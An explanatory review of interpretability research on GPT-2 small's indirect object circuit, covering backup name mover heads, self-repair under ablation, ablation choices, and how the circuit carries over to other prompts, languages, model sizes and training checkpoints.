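Removing the heads in groups shows their redundancy. Removing the three name movers reduced the model's margin in favor of the right name by 0.28, and removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, but removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30. The effects of removing each head alone add up to only 0.67. With all eleven removed, the margin was still about 1.27, so other components can also distinguish Mary from John.

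Gong and colleagues then asked whether their top eight heads could complete a circuit that lacked backups. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the model and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. The gap between the two falls was 0.47 when the circuit had no backups, 0.30 with the documented backups and 0.24 with the top eight heads by growth. The abstract instead gives a fall from 0.75 to 0.21. These figures aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 3.09, because they come from a single removal instead of a search for the worst one.

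A small gap doesn't show that the added heads are the right ones. Eight heads chosen only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap to 0.18, but just one of them was a documented backup. So Gong and colleagues ran a second test. They removed the name movers along with each candidate set, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 for the growth set and 1.24 for random heads, a modest advantage. The growth set matched the output probabilities much better than random heads did.

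### Why the cost of the same knockout varies

When Gong and colleagues knocked out the three heads, the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Wang and colleagues reported a 5% drop for the same heads, but they used different prompts and a different ablation.

Gong and colleagues used one sentence template that always names the indirect object first, with 96 prompts for each random seed, while Wang and colleagues used 15 templates in both orders. The smaller starting value makes the same loss a larger percentage, but it can't explain the whole difference, since a loss of 0.28 would still be 8% of 3.56.

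Gong and colleagues also used zero ablation, which, unlike Wang and colleagues' mean ablation, removes the constant part of the heads' output as well.

Ahmad and colleagues, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to compare such choices. Suppose a component has the value 5 on one prompt and 3 on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Only the distance from the midpoint, 4, distinguishes the two. On the first prompt:

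- Replacing 5 with 4 removes the signal.
- Replacing 5 with 3, as resampling from the matched prompt would, reverses it.
- Replacing 5 with 0 reverses it and makes it four times as strong.

On the second prompt, zero lies on the same side of the midpoint as the original value of 3, so the same ablation strengthens the signal fourfold instead. Zero ablation can therefore do much more than remove information, and its effect can differ from prompt to prompt. Ahmad and colleagues measured this mainly in single neurons that help a model judge whether statements are true, so applying it to the name movers is an inference. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report how much each ablation hurts performance on the same prompts, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

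The choice of ablation matters less for identifying the backups. Growth scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whether Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with zeros, averages, values from other prompts or random noise with matching statistics.

### Looking for backups in other models and tasks

GPT-2 small is the only model with a documented list of backup name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore tested eight other models, from Pythia 160M to Llama 3.1 8B, on a different behavior. They gave each model a random token sequence twice and measured how well it predicted the second copy. They used the four strongest induction heads, which support this kind of repetition, as the primary set.

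In all eight models, removing ten more heads chosen by growth did about 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random ones. In three of the eight, removing the next ten induction heads did more damage than removing the ten chosen by growth. AtP\*, which needs only the intact model, did slightly better than growth on average. Growth therefore finds important heads in other models, but the evidence that it finds backups better than simpler methods comes from GPT-2 small.

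A further test suggests that growth is a rough guide to how much each head compensates. Gong and colleagues removed a primary set, froze one head at a time at its original output, and measured the extra damage. Across prompts that tested the name movers, the rank correlation between growth and this damage averaged only 0.20. Across four types of head, it averaged 0.12.

Not every search for backups succeeds. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between nouns for people and nouns for things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one such as "storm". In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found a circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between such prompts. After they removed the circuit's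 connections, the best circuit they found in what was left recovered no more than 0.04% of the difference in any model. When they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement recovered 1.6% to 5.6%.

This is evidence against a second compact circuit that works independently of the first. Punzo and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that a different search would find.

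Removing a whole circuit is also a different test from removing only the name movers. Removing the name movers takes out the last step but leaves the S-inhibition heads in place, so the backups still receive the signal for which name to avoid. Removing a whole circuit can also cut off the information that a backup would need. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP, and a late head that depended on that MLP would be left with little useful input. A test of whether a late component has a backup therefore needs to remove that component alone and leave everything before it intact.

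## Why other heads appear to take over

Removing the three name movers deletes most of what GPT-2 small writes in favor of "Mary", yet the logit difference barely falls. This is a case of self-repair, where removing a component changes the output less than its direct effect predicts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

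Here Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit when the rest of the model can respond, and Δ*DE* is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

This number doesn't explain why the loss was smaller than expected. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can operate in the same model.

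### Training with dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads come from dropout. Dropout disables random parts of a model during training, so the model does better if other parts can do the same job.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers. They prompted it with unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the model's top prediction, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

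Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout. Dropout could still make it stronger in GPT-2 small, and testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout. McGrath and colleagues also removed whole layers instead of single heads, so they may have seen a different mechanism from the one behind the backup name movers.

### A change of scale in the final normalization

Some self-repair needs no other head or MLP to respond, because removing a head also changes the scale of the final normalization. If the removal shortens the residual stream, the scaling factor falls from *S* to *S′* and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing after it but the normalization, Rushing and Nanda derive

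$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

For example, the correct token's logit might be 15 above the average token's, with one head contributing 1 of that 15. If removing the head makes *S*/*S′* equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −1.02. The logit then falls by 0.72 instead of 1, so a 2% change in scale makes it look as if 28% of the head's direct effect has been repaired.

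Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream. Components that predict the same token write in similar directions, so removing one reduces the stream's length, and an unrelated replacement doesn't restore it. Rushing and Nanda tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia 160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The stream got shorter on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Attention and MLP run in parallel in each Pythia layer, so only the final normalization comes after this head and could have caused the increase.

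Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for around 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. For each token, they divided the repair from normalization by the head's direct effect and capped the result between 0 and 100%, then averaged the results. The figure is therefore a share of the direct effect, although the paper also describes it as a share of self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and a self-repair of 0.6, and normalization supplies 0.3, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

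One reason for the imprecision is that self-repair varies widely from token to token. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 in Pythia 410M show self-repair on average, but on single tokens it ranges from almost nothing to more than the head's direct effect. Head 20.14 often has a large direct effect, but there is no clear relation between that effect and the change in the logit. A test on a handful of prompts could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate self-repair.

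Normalization can't explain what happens to the name movers, though. For a logit difference, the formula rearranges to

$$\text{new difference} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{old difference} + \Delta DE)$$

so the normalization only multiplies what is left. On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, the name movers supplied 2.52 of a logit difference of 2.57, which leaves about 0.05. The normalization would have to multiply that by more than 30 to reach the 2.29 they measured. Gong and colleagues also repeated their search for backups with the normalization held fixed. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in effect, and they stood out more clearly from the other heads.

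### Less to suppress

A later component that counteracts a head can also produce self-repair. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*.

Head 10.7 lowers the scores of names that earlier heads have already made likely, so it has less to lower when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this behavior, called copy suppression, explains 39% of the self-repair on the indirect object task.

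MLP layers can have the same effect. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers push down the model's top prediction, and do so less after an attention layer is removed. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this to single neurons, which they call erasure neurons. They removed head 30.8 from Llama 7B and looked for the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most. In over 40% of cases, that neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

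However, they picked the top neuron separately for each token from a layer of 11,008, so some neuron will look important by chance. A few neurons together can also appear to repair more than the whole layer does, because many others shift slightly the other way. The neurons also differ between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so there is no fixed set of "repair neurons" to add to a circuit.

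Less suppression can bring an opposing head's effect up to zero, but head 10.7's effect becomes positive when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the head's total effect by replacing its output with the output it produces on a three-name prompt. Head 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 1.25 with the name movers in place and raised it by 0.27 with them gone. Suppressing "Mary" less could account for the first 1.25 of that change, but not the remaining 0.27. The head might instead attend to "John" and suppress that name once the name movers are gone, which would help the right answer, but these measurements don't show where it attends.

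### A signal that several heads can use

Rushing and Nanda also suggest a more general explanation for backup heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a running guess at the next token, and heads in several layers can do the same job. The S-inhibition heads' signal about which name to avoid would be available to all of them. The first capable head copies the name, and its output makes later heads less likely to copy it again. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is still available, and a later head uses it.

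When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. But this change is equivalent to deleting every head and MLP in between, so it doesn't identify which of them had been keeping the backups from moving names. In GPT-2 medium, they found that head 21.1 contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as the hypothesis predicts. However, they report informally that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to get repaired.

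The explanations that involve a changed response can't apply to backup heads 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so they compute their outputs before any name mover has written anything. Removing the name movers can't change what 9.0 and 9.7 write, only how the later MLPs and normalization treat it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that 9.0 has nearly the same effect with or without the name movers. Head 9.0 is therefore better described as a weak name mover than as a head that takes over.

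### Opposition that exists before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues propose one explanation for all of this. They argue that later components already respond to the strength of an earlier signal in the intact model, and that ablation only reveals this response by changing the signal.

To test the idea, they put every replacement value on one scale. Take two matched prompts with opposite answers, and let a component have the value *a* on the first and *a′* on the second. Replacing its value on the first prompt with *v* gives the dose

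$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 substitutes the value from the other prompt. For the values 5 and 3 from the previous section, replacing 5 with zero is a dose of −4, and replacing 3 with zero on the matched prompt is a dose of +4.

They then measure how much a later head contributes at each dose. They replace that head's output with its output on the matched prompt, where the earlier component has the mirrored dose, and record how far the margin for the right answer falls. Their claim is that this contribution *E*, a total effect, follows a straight line:

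$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept, "own", is the head's contribution when the earlier signal is neutral. The slope γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. A head with a negative slope is called a counterweight because it contributes more as the earlier signal weakens.

Suppose a head has an intercept of +0.1 and a slope of −0.5. It contributes −0.4 in the intact model, +0.1 at dose 0 and +0.6 at dose −1. An experimenter who compares the intact model with a single ablation would see the head's contribution change from negative to positive, and might conclude that the head had switched on. Its apparent strength as a backup would depend on the dose.

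Experimenters don't usually choose that dose. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose that mean ablation gives for the two name movers in layer 9, the median was close to 0 for both. But the dose was outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6. The heads' responses level off that far out, so the straight line no longer holds.

### The test on GPT-2 small

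For the indirect object task, Ahmad and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. They varied the dose of heads 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which can respond because they come after layer 9. Seven of the ten followed the line, all with negative slopes.

The table lists their slopes next to the total effects reported by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who removed all three name movers. The roles come from Wang and colleagues.

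| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the line | Effect on the logit difference before and after removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative | −0.886 | Yes | −1.25, then +0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes | −0.36, then +0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes | +0.05, then +0.31 |
| 11.6 | None | −0.058 | Yes | Not reported |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes | Part of the removed group |
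| 11.10 | Negative | −0.035 | No, curved | Not reported after removal |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes | Rises by 0.07 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes | Changes by 0.02 at most |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No measurable slope | Rises by 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No measurable slope | Changes by 0.02 at most |

Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup name mover, but it isn't one of the eight that Wang and colleagues listed. The label may still be right, since Gong and colleagues found 11.6 in a separate search for heads that could act as backups. Without 11.6, six of the nine reachable heads from the original circuit follow the line, including four of the six reachable backups.

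Head 10.7 has the largest slope, seven times the next largest. It also explains why 11.10 doesn't follow the line, because it absorbs most of the change that 11.10 would otherwise respond to. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the two name movers, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, to −0.27.

Judging from their weights, these heads seem to receive the signal through their queries. Across the ten heads, the slope was larger where the head's query weights were better aligned with what the name movers write (a rank correlation of 0.82). There was no such relation for keys or values. This fits copy suppression, where the current prediction changes the head's query, though ten heads are a small sample.

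The evidence that the response is linear is weaker than the evidence that it is gradual. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then checked them at +½ and −½, where 38 of the 40 new averages fell within two standard errors. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve could also have passed this check. The count of seven also depends on the analysis. With a different reference convention, all ten heads qualify. Without the data from dose +1, two of the reachable heads no longer qualify, and an S-inhibition head that can't respond to the name movers now does.

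### Dormant heads or standing opposition

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active when the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues reject this and say that removal only releases opposition that was already there. The two groups measured different things:

| | Gong and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Heads changed | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | 9.6 and 9.9, with 10.0 free to respond |
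| Change | Output set to zero | Signal varied by dose |
| Main measure | Growth in the size of a head's ablation effect, over the whole vocabulary | Signed total effect on the margin between the two names |
| Backups that can respond | All but 9.0 and 9.7 | The same six, but 9.0 and 9.7 excluded from the fit |

A negative slope doesn't settle the disagreement. A head with an intercept of +0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, but "dormant backup" describes it equally well. A straight line is evidence against a sudden switch, but it is compatible with a head that takes over gradually. The takeover also seems gradual in Gong and colleagues' own results, since the backups' contribution rose as the researchers removed more of the name movers.

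A head's effect in the intact model helps distinguish the two accounts. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 work against the right answer in the intact model and support it after the intervention, which fits standing opposition. Head 10.2 already helps slightly in the intact model and then helps more, which fits a gradual takeover better. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly respond in either test. The term "backup name mover" therefore covers heads that behave differently, and a single explanation for all eight is unlikely. A fairer comparison would vary the strength of all three name movers and report each backup's signed contribution at every step, including in the intact model.

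### Choosing and reporting an ablation

Even without removing the name movers as a group, an experimenter can detect that a head's effect depends on others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising and denoising differ by an interaction term:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

Putting head 9.9's normal output into a run on a three-name prompt raises the logit difference by 2.58. Removing that output from a normal run, the noising test, lowers the difference by only 0.29. By that test alone, head 9.9 ranks twelfth, although it is the strongest name mover. The interaction is −2.28, so the head writes a strong signal that the intact model can largely do without.

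The interaction shrinks when the two prompts are more alike. Across GPT-2 small's heads, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.51 with three-name prompts and 0.92 when the only difference between the prompts was that the two names were exchanged. But similar prompts aren't always better, because exchanging the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, and all four induction heads then drop out of the top 26.

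The replacement value also matters. For a task with two possible answers, such as true or false, the common choices compare as follows:

| Replacement | Dose | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Different for every pair, sometimes far outside −1 to +1 | Often changes the final normalization most |
| Average over a balanced set of prompts | About 0 on average | Extreme on pairs whose two values are close together |
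| Output on a random prompt from the same task | Near +1 or −1 | About half the draws leave the signal in place |
| Output on the matched prompt with the opposite answer | −1 | Reverses the signal instead of removing it |
| Midpoint of the matched pair | 0 | Requires matched prompts |

On the indirect object task, a random prompt usually contains two other names, so its output favors neither "Mary" nor "John" and comes closer to removing the signal.

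Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization, and using path patching where possible. They think self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than it might seem, because on ordinary text the repair is partial and the most important components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Narrow tasks are riskier, as the 5% drop on the indirect object task shows.

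The two most useful numbers for a suspected mover head are its direct effect and its total effect. Other experimenters can interpret the gap between them only if the report also says which heads were removed, where the replacement values came from, how normalization was handled, and how much the results varied across prompts. The full set of removed heads matters because their effects aren't additive. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68.

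## Repeating the analysis with other prompts, model sizes and training stages

Most of the detailed evidence on name mover heads comes from one model and one kind of sentence. Researchers have also tried other sentences, other languages, larger models and earlier stages of training, and they often report that the circuit carries over. That can mean three different things:

| Claim | What the experimenter has to show |
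|---|---|
| Same behavior | The model still prefers "Mary" to "John" |
| Same algorithm | The model still detects the repeated name, turns attention away from it and copies the other one |
| Same heads | The same heads still carry out those steps |

A model can choose the right name by another method, and the same heads can do the same job badly. Head numbers don't match across models, so the claim that the same heads are involved makes sense only within one model, when comparing prompts, languages or checkpoints.

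### Prompts that repeat both names

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary between the two clauses. The model then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length doesn't explain the increase. The errors rose as the circuit implied they would, but a model that discarded every repeated name would have no name left to choose, and GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about three times out of four.

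Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the circuit on such prompts. One set added a sentence such as "Mary was happy". A second set added that and another sentence about Mary, so her name appeared three times. They expected the circuit to fail on the first set and to favor "John" on the second, where "Mary" is the most repeated name. The table gives the average logit difference over 200 prompts of each kind. The last column is for a larger circuit they built afterwards.

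| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit's performance hardly drops, and with three mentions of "Mary" its logit difference is 2.6 times the model's. The circuit is therefore not faithful to the model on these prompts.

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how experimenters test a circuit. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads and induction heads only at the second "John", the only repeated name in the original prompts. The test replaces everything else with averages, including the output of the same heads at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore never receive the information that "Mary" was repeated too, so the test itself determines which name the circuit avoids. Nainani and colleagues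 call this "S2 Hacking".

This is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6, which splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but in the circuit puts more than twice as much on "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favor "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually gets the answer right. It is less clear why they favor "John". In the example prompts, the second "John" always comes after the extra mentions of "Mary", so a preference for the latest repeated name would be enough to explain it.

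Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on these prompts. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no other head had a direct effect large enough to count as a new name mover. Restoring the connections that carry information from the extra mentions of "Mary" brought the circuit's output close to the model's. This added 10 connections to the original 110 for one extra mention and 20 for two. The larger circuits still account for only 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% on ordinary prompts.

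So the model uses the same 26 heads, but "remove all repeated names" is a poor description of what they do. Signals against both names reach the end of the prompt, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

The order of the names also matters, with both the model and the larger circuit doing better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues suspect that this is due to head 2.2, a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name came first. But if this attention strengthens the record of Mary's name, the S-inhibition heads should steer attention away from "Mary" more, and the model should do worse. They leave the details to later work.

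Their figures are also hard to compare with Wang and colleagues' 23.4%. Nainani and colleagues write that the model picks "Mary" over "John" about 89% of the time when her name appears twice. A logit difference of 2.12 converts to the same probability, so the 89% seems to describe the average prompt rather than the share of prompts the model answers correctly.

### Why one paper reports 79.7% and another 99.3%

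Part of the gap comes from differences in scoring. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* let the model write its answer and required the first word to be exactly the indirect object's name.

The scoring rule explains less of the gap than one might expect. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) scored GPT-2 small on one set of prompts using both kinds of rule. The right name outscored the wrong one 99.5% of the time and was the model's top prediction 97.5% of the time, a difference of only two percentage points.

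Most of the remaining difference comes from one phrase, "the keys". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used 300 prompts with eight possible objects, including "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase and on 19 of the other 255, so without the phrase its accuracy would have been 92.5% instead of 79.7%. The 79.7% was also the lowest result from five random sets of prompts, which averaged 83.3%.

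The paper doesn't report what the model wrote instead. A likely candidate is "the", since "the keys to the" is a common phrase. If so, "Mary" may still have outscored "John" on these prompts, and the name movers may have worked normally. Comparing the two names' logits on the 45 prompts would show whether "Mary" scored higher.

The paper's main aim was to find features inside the model that mark its failures. It passed the residual stream at the input to layer 8 through a sparse autoencoder and compared the 24,576 features on failed and successful prompts. An automatic labeler had described the strongest marker as relating to cryptographic keys. This feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, which add up to the number of prompts containing the word "keys", so it responded to the word rather than to a fault in the circuit.

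Three checks in the paper support this reading:

- Removing the feature didn't help. Accuracy on the prompts with keys went from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt.
- A simple classifier predicted failure as well from the raw residual stream as from the 100 best features.
- The other four sets of prompts each put a different feature at the top, although the model kept failing on 75% or more of the prompts with keys.

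The audit used activations from before layers 9 and 10, where the name movers run, so it also couldn't have shown whether they failed. Anyone building a new set of prompts should report accuracy separately for each object and give both scores.

### Name order and wording

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. Their method, ACC++, needs one run of the model per prompt:

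1. Start with the components that directly affect the answer's logit.
2. For an attention head among them, split what earlier components wrote into the directions that the head's QK matrix reads.
3. Remove the pieces that contribute most to the head's attention, one at a time, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the causes of that attention.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those pieces.

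They then compared the circuits for pairs of prompts by the share of connections they had in common, counting a connection as shared only if it used the same direction in both. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first. In Pythia 160M, they formed smaller groups based on the sentence's wording.

In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 took part in both groups, but the combined signals it received at the end of the prompt pointed in roughly opposite directions for the two name orders. Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms. When the subject comes first, as in a prompt about Jack and Kelly where Jack gives away a basketball, several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 detects that mark. When the indirect object comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel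 structure.

A single mechanism could also produce the opposite directions. *Talking Heads*, discussed earlier, showed that moving along one direction shifts head 9.9's attention from one name position to the other. Such a signal should change sign when the order of the names changes, even though the algorithm stays the same. The evidence for two mechanisms is mainly the verbal descriptions, which a language model wrote. These descriptions predicted activity better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from 2024. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

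In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for caution. They used a simpler task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found each circuit with ACDC, an automated method that deletes connections that make little difference.

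The circuits looked specialized for different ranges of token frequency, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found for one range also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction on the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, the method keeps only some of them, and small differences in the data can determine which ones.

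To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six models where the rules used different components. Researchers comparing two circuits can therefore run each one on the other's prompts. The result also depends on which connections the experimenter keeps. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

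These findings don't refute Franco and colleagues, whose differences concern directions inside a head. Makou and colleagues didn't test for specialization at that level.

### Chinese and other languages

Zhang and colleagues translated the task into Chinese and studied three models: the multilingual BLOOM-560M, the English GPT-2 small, and CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small.

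Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about heads in BLOOM by measuring how often each head contributed strongly in each language, using 50 prompts per language. The correlation between English and Chinese was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English prompts and an unrelated English task about verb tense. The second figure serves as a baseline because some heads are active on almost any text. Path patching and tests of individual heads showed that most of the important heads had the same role in both languages.

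Comparing GPT-2 small with CPM, a Chinese model, gives good evidence that separately trained models can learn the same algorithm for selecting a name. The two models share no training data, and their name movers have different head numbers. In CPM, heads 8.9 and 9.10 copy the indirect object, while 11.7 copies both names. When the researchers ablated CPM's S-inhibition head 7.0, the name movers stopped preferring the indirect object and promoted both names.

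The match isn't complete, because Zhang and colleagues found no negative name movers in CPM. Instead, head 11.2 lowers the repeated name's score, much as some heads in GPT-2 medium and Pythia do. The behavior is also weaker in CPM, which preferred the right name 84.5% of the time but ranked it first only 57.5% of the time. Models with the same types of heads therefore don't necessarily perform equally well.

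Franco and colleagues studied the signals that the shared heads receive. They traced circuits in the multilingual model mGPT for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names, and then by language within each group. Some signals are therefore common to all four languages and others aren't, even where the heads are the same.

More closely related languages also had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and a measure of syntactic distance was 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma 2 2B. But this is weak evidence, because four languages give only six pairs and each language appears in three of them.

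### Training and model size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the task through training. They used Pythia because its developers saved each model at 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens. They measured behavior in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion.

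All the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the task. Larger models didn't always learn it faster. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

Name mover behavior appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, during or just before the rise in performance. This timing is approximate, partly because checkpoints after the first 512 training steps are about 2 billion tokens apart, so only three or four fall in that window. Tigges and colleagues also summed the scores only for heads in the circuit they had found at each checkpoint. They note that circuits mean little before the model can do the task, so the name mover scores and performance aren't fully independent.

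The heads that do the copying can change during training. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training, but the model could still copy names. Other heads may have compensated, as they do after an ablation, but Tigges and colleagues didn't test this.

What counts as a name mover here is looser than in GPT-2 small. A head had to pass two tests:

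- Its copy score, defined as in Wang and colleagues' work, had to exceed 10%.
- Patching the head had to lower the logit difference.

The 10% threshold is low, since the name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%, so the second test probably filters out more heads than the first. Neither test checks that the head attends to "Mary" when it writes her name. A claim that head 4.6 lost its role is stronger if it is also supported by measurements of the head's attention and direct effect before and after the loss.

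To test whether the algorithm stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues worked backwards through the circuit at each checkpoint. They measured three shares:

| Stage | Heads expected to matter | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the logits | Name movers and copy suppression heads | Above 70% |
| Effect on the name movers | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |
| Effect on the S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate token heads | Generally above 50% |

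The shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. They were also high in the larger models, although the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the others, used no duplicate token heads. Because the researchers reclassified the heads at every checkpoint, this is evidence that the sequence of steps stays stable while the heads carrying it out change. The evidence is coarse, since unclassified heads supply up to half of the effect at some stages.

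Circuits in larger models also contained more components, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size on this task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share each role as models grow. Larger models therefore probably have more name movers, each with a smaller effect. Franco and colleagues' circuits don't show the same growth, averaging 85 nodes in GPT-2 small and 87 in the larger Gemma 2 2B. However, their method sets a separate threshold for each model, which may hide a difference.

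All the Pythia models share the same design and training set, so agreement among them is weak evidence about other model families. Gemma 2 2B and the multilingual models extend the evidence somewhat. Elhelo and Geva found name-copying heads in Llama 3.1 70B, but their task only required the model to copy a name, not to choose between two.

### Models trained only on this task

A model can also solve the task without the algorithm that GPT-2 small uses. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trained tiny models, with no MLPs or normalization, only on a symbolic version of the task. Each input is a start marker, two names, one of those names again, and an end marker, and the model must then output the other name. There are six names, so only 60 inputs exist.

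With one layer and one head, the model gave each name a probability of about 0.5. With two heads it was always right. As described earlier, one head writes roughly the sum of the two names' vectors and the other roughly their difference, so their outputs combine as

$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}$$

The real outputs are messier, because the second head also writes partly along the sum. But neither head alone does what a name mover does in GPT-2 small.

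The architecture rules out GPT-2 small's method of selection. In a one-layer model, the query at the end marker is the same for every input, and each key depends only on the token at that position. If the first two names have attention scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the ratio of the attention they receive is

$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} = e^{\,s_1 - s_2}$$

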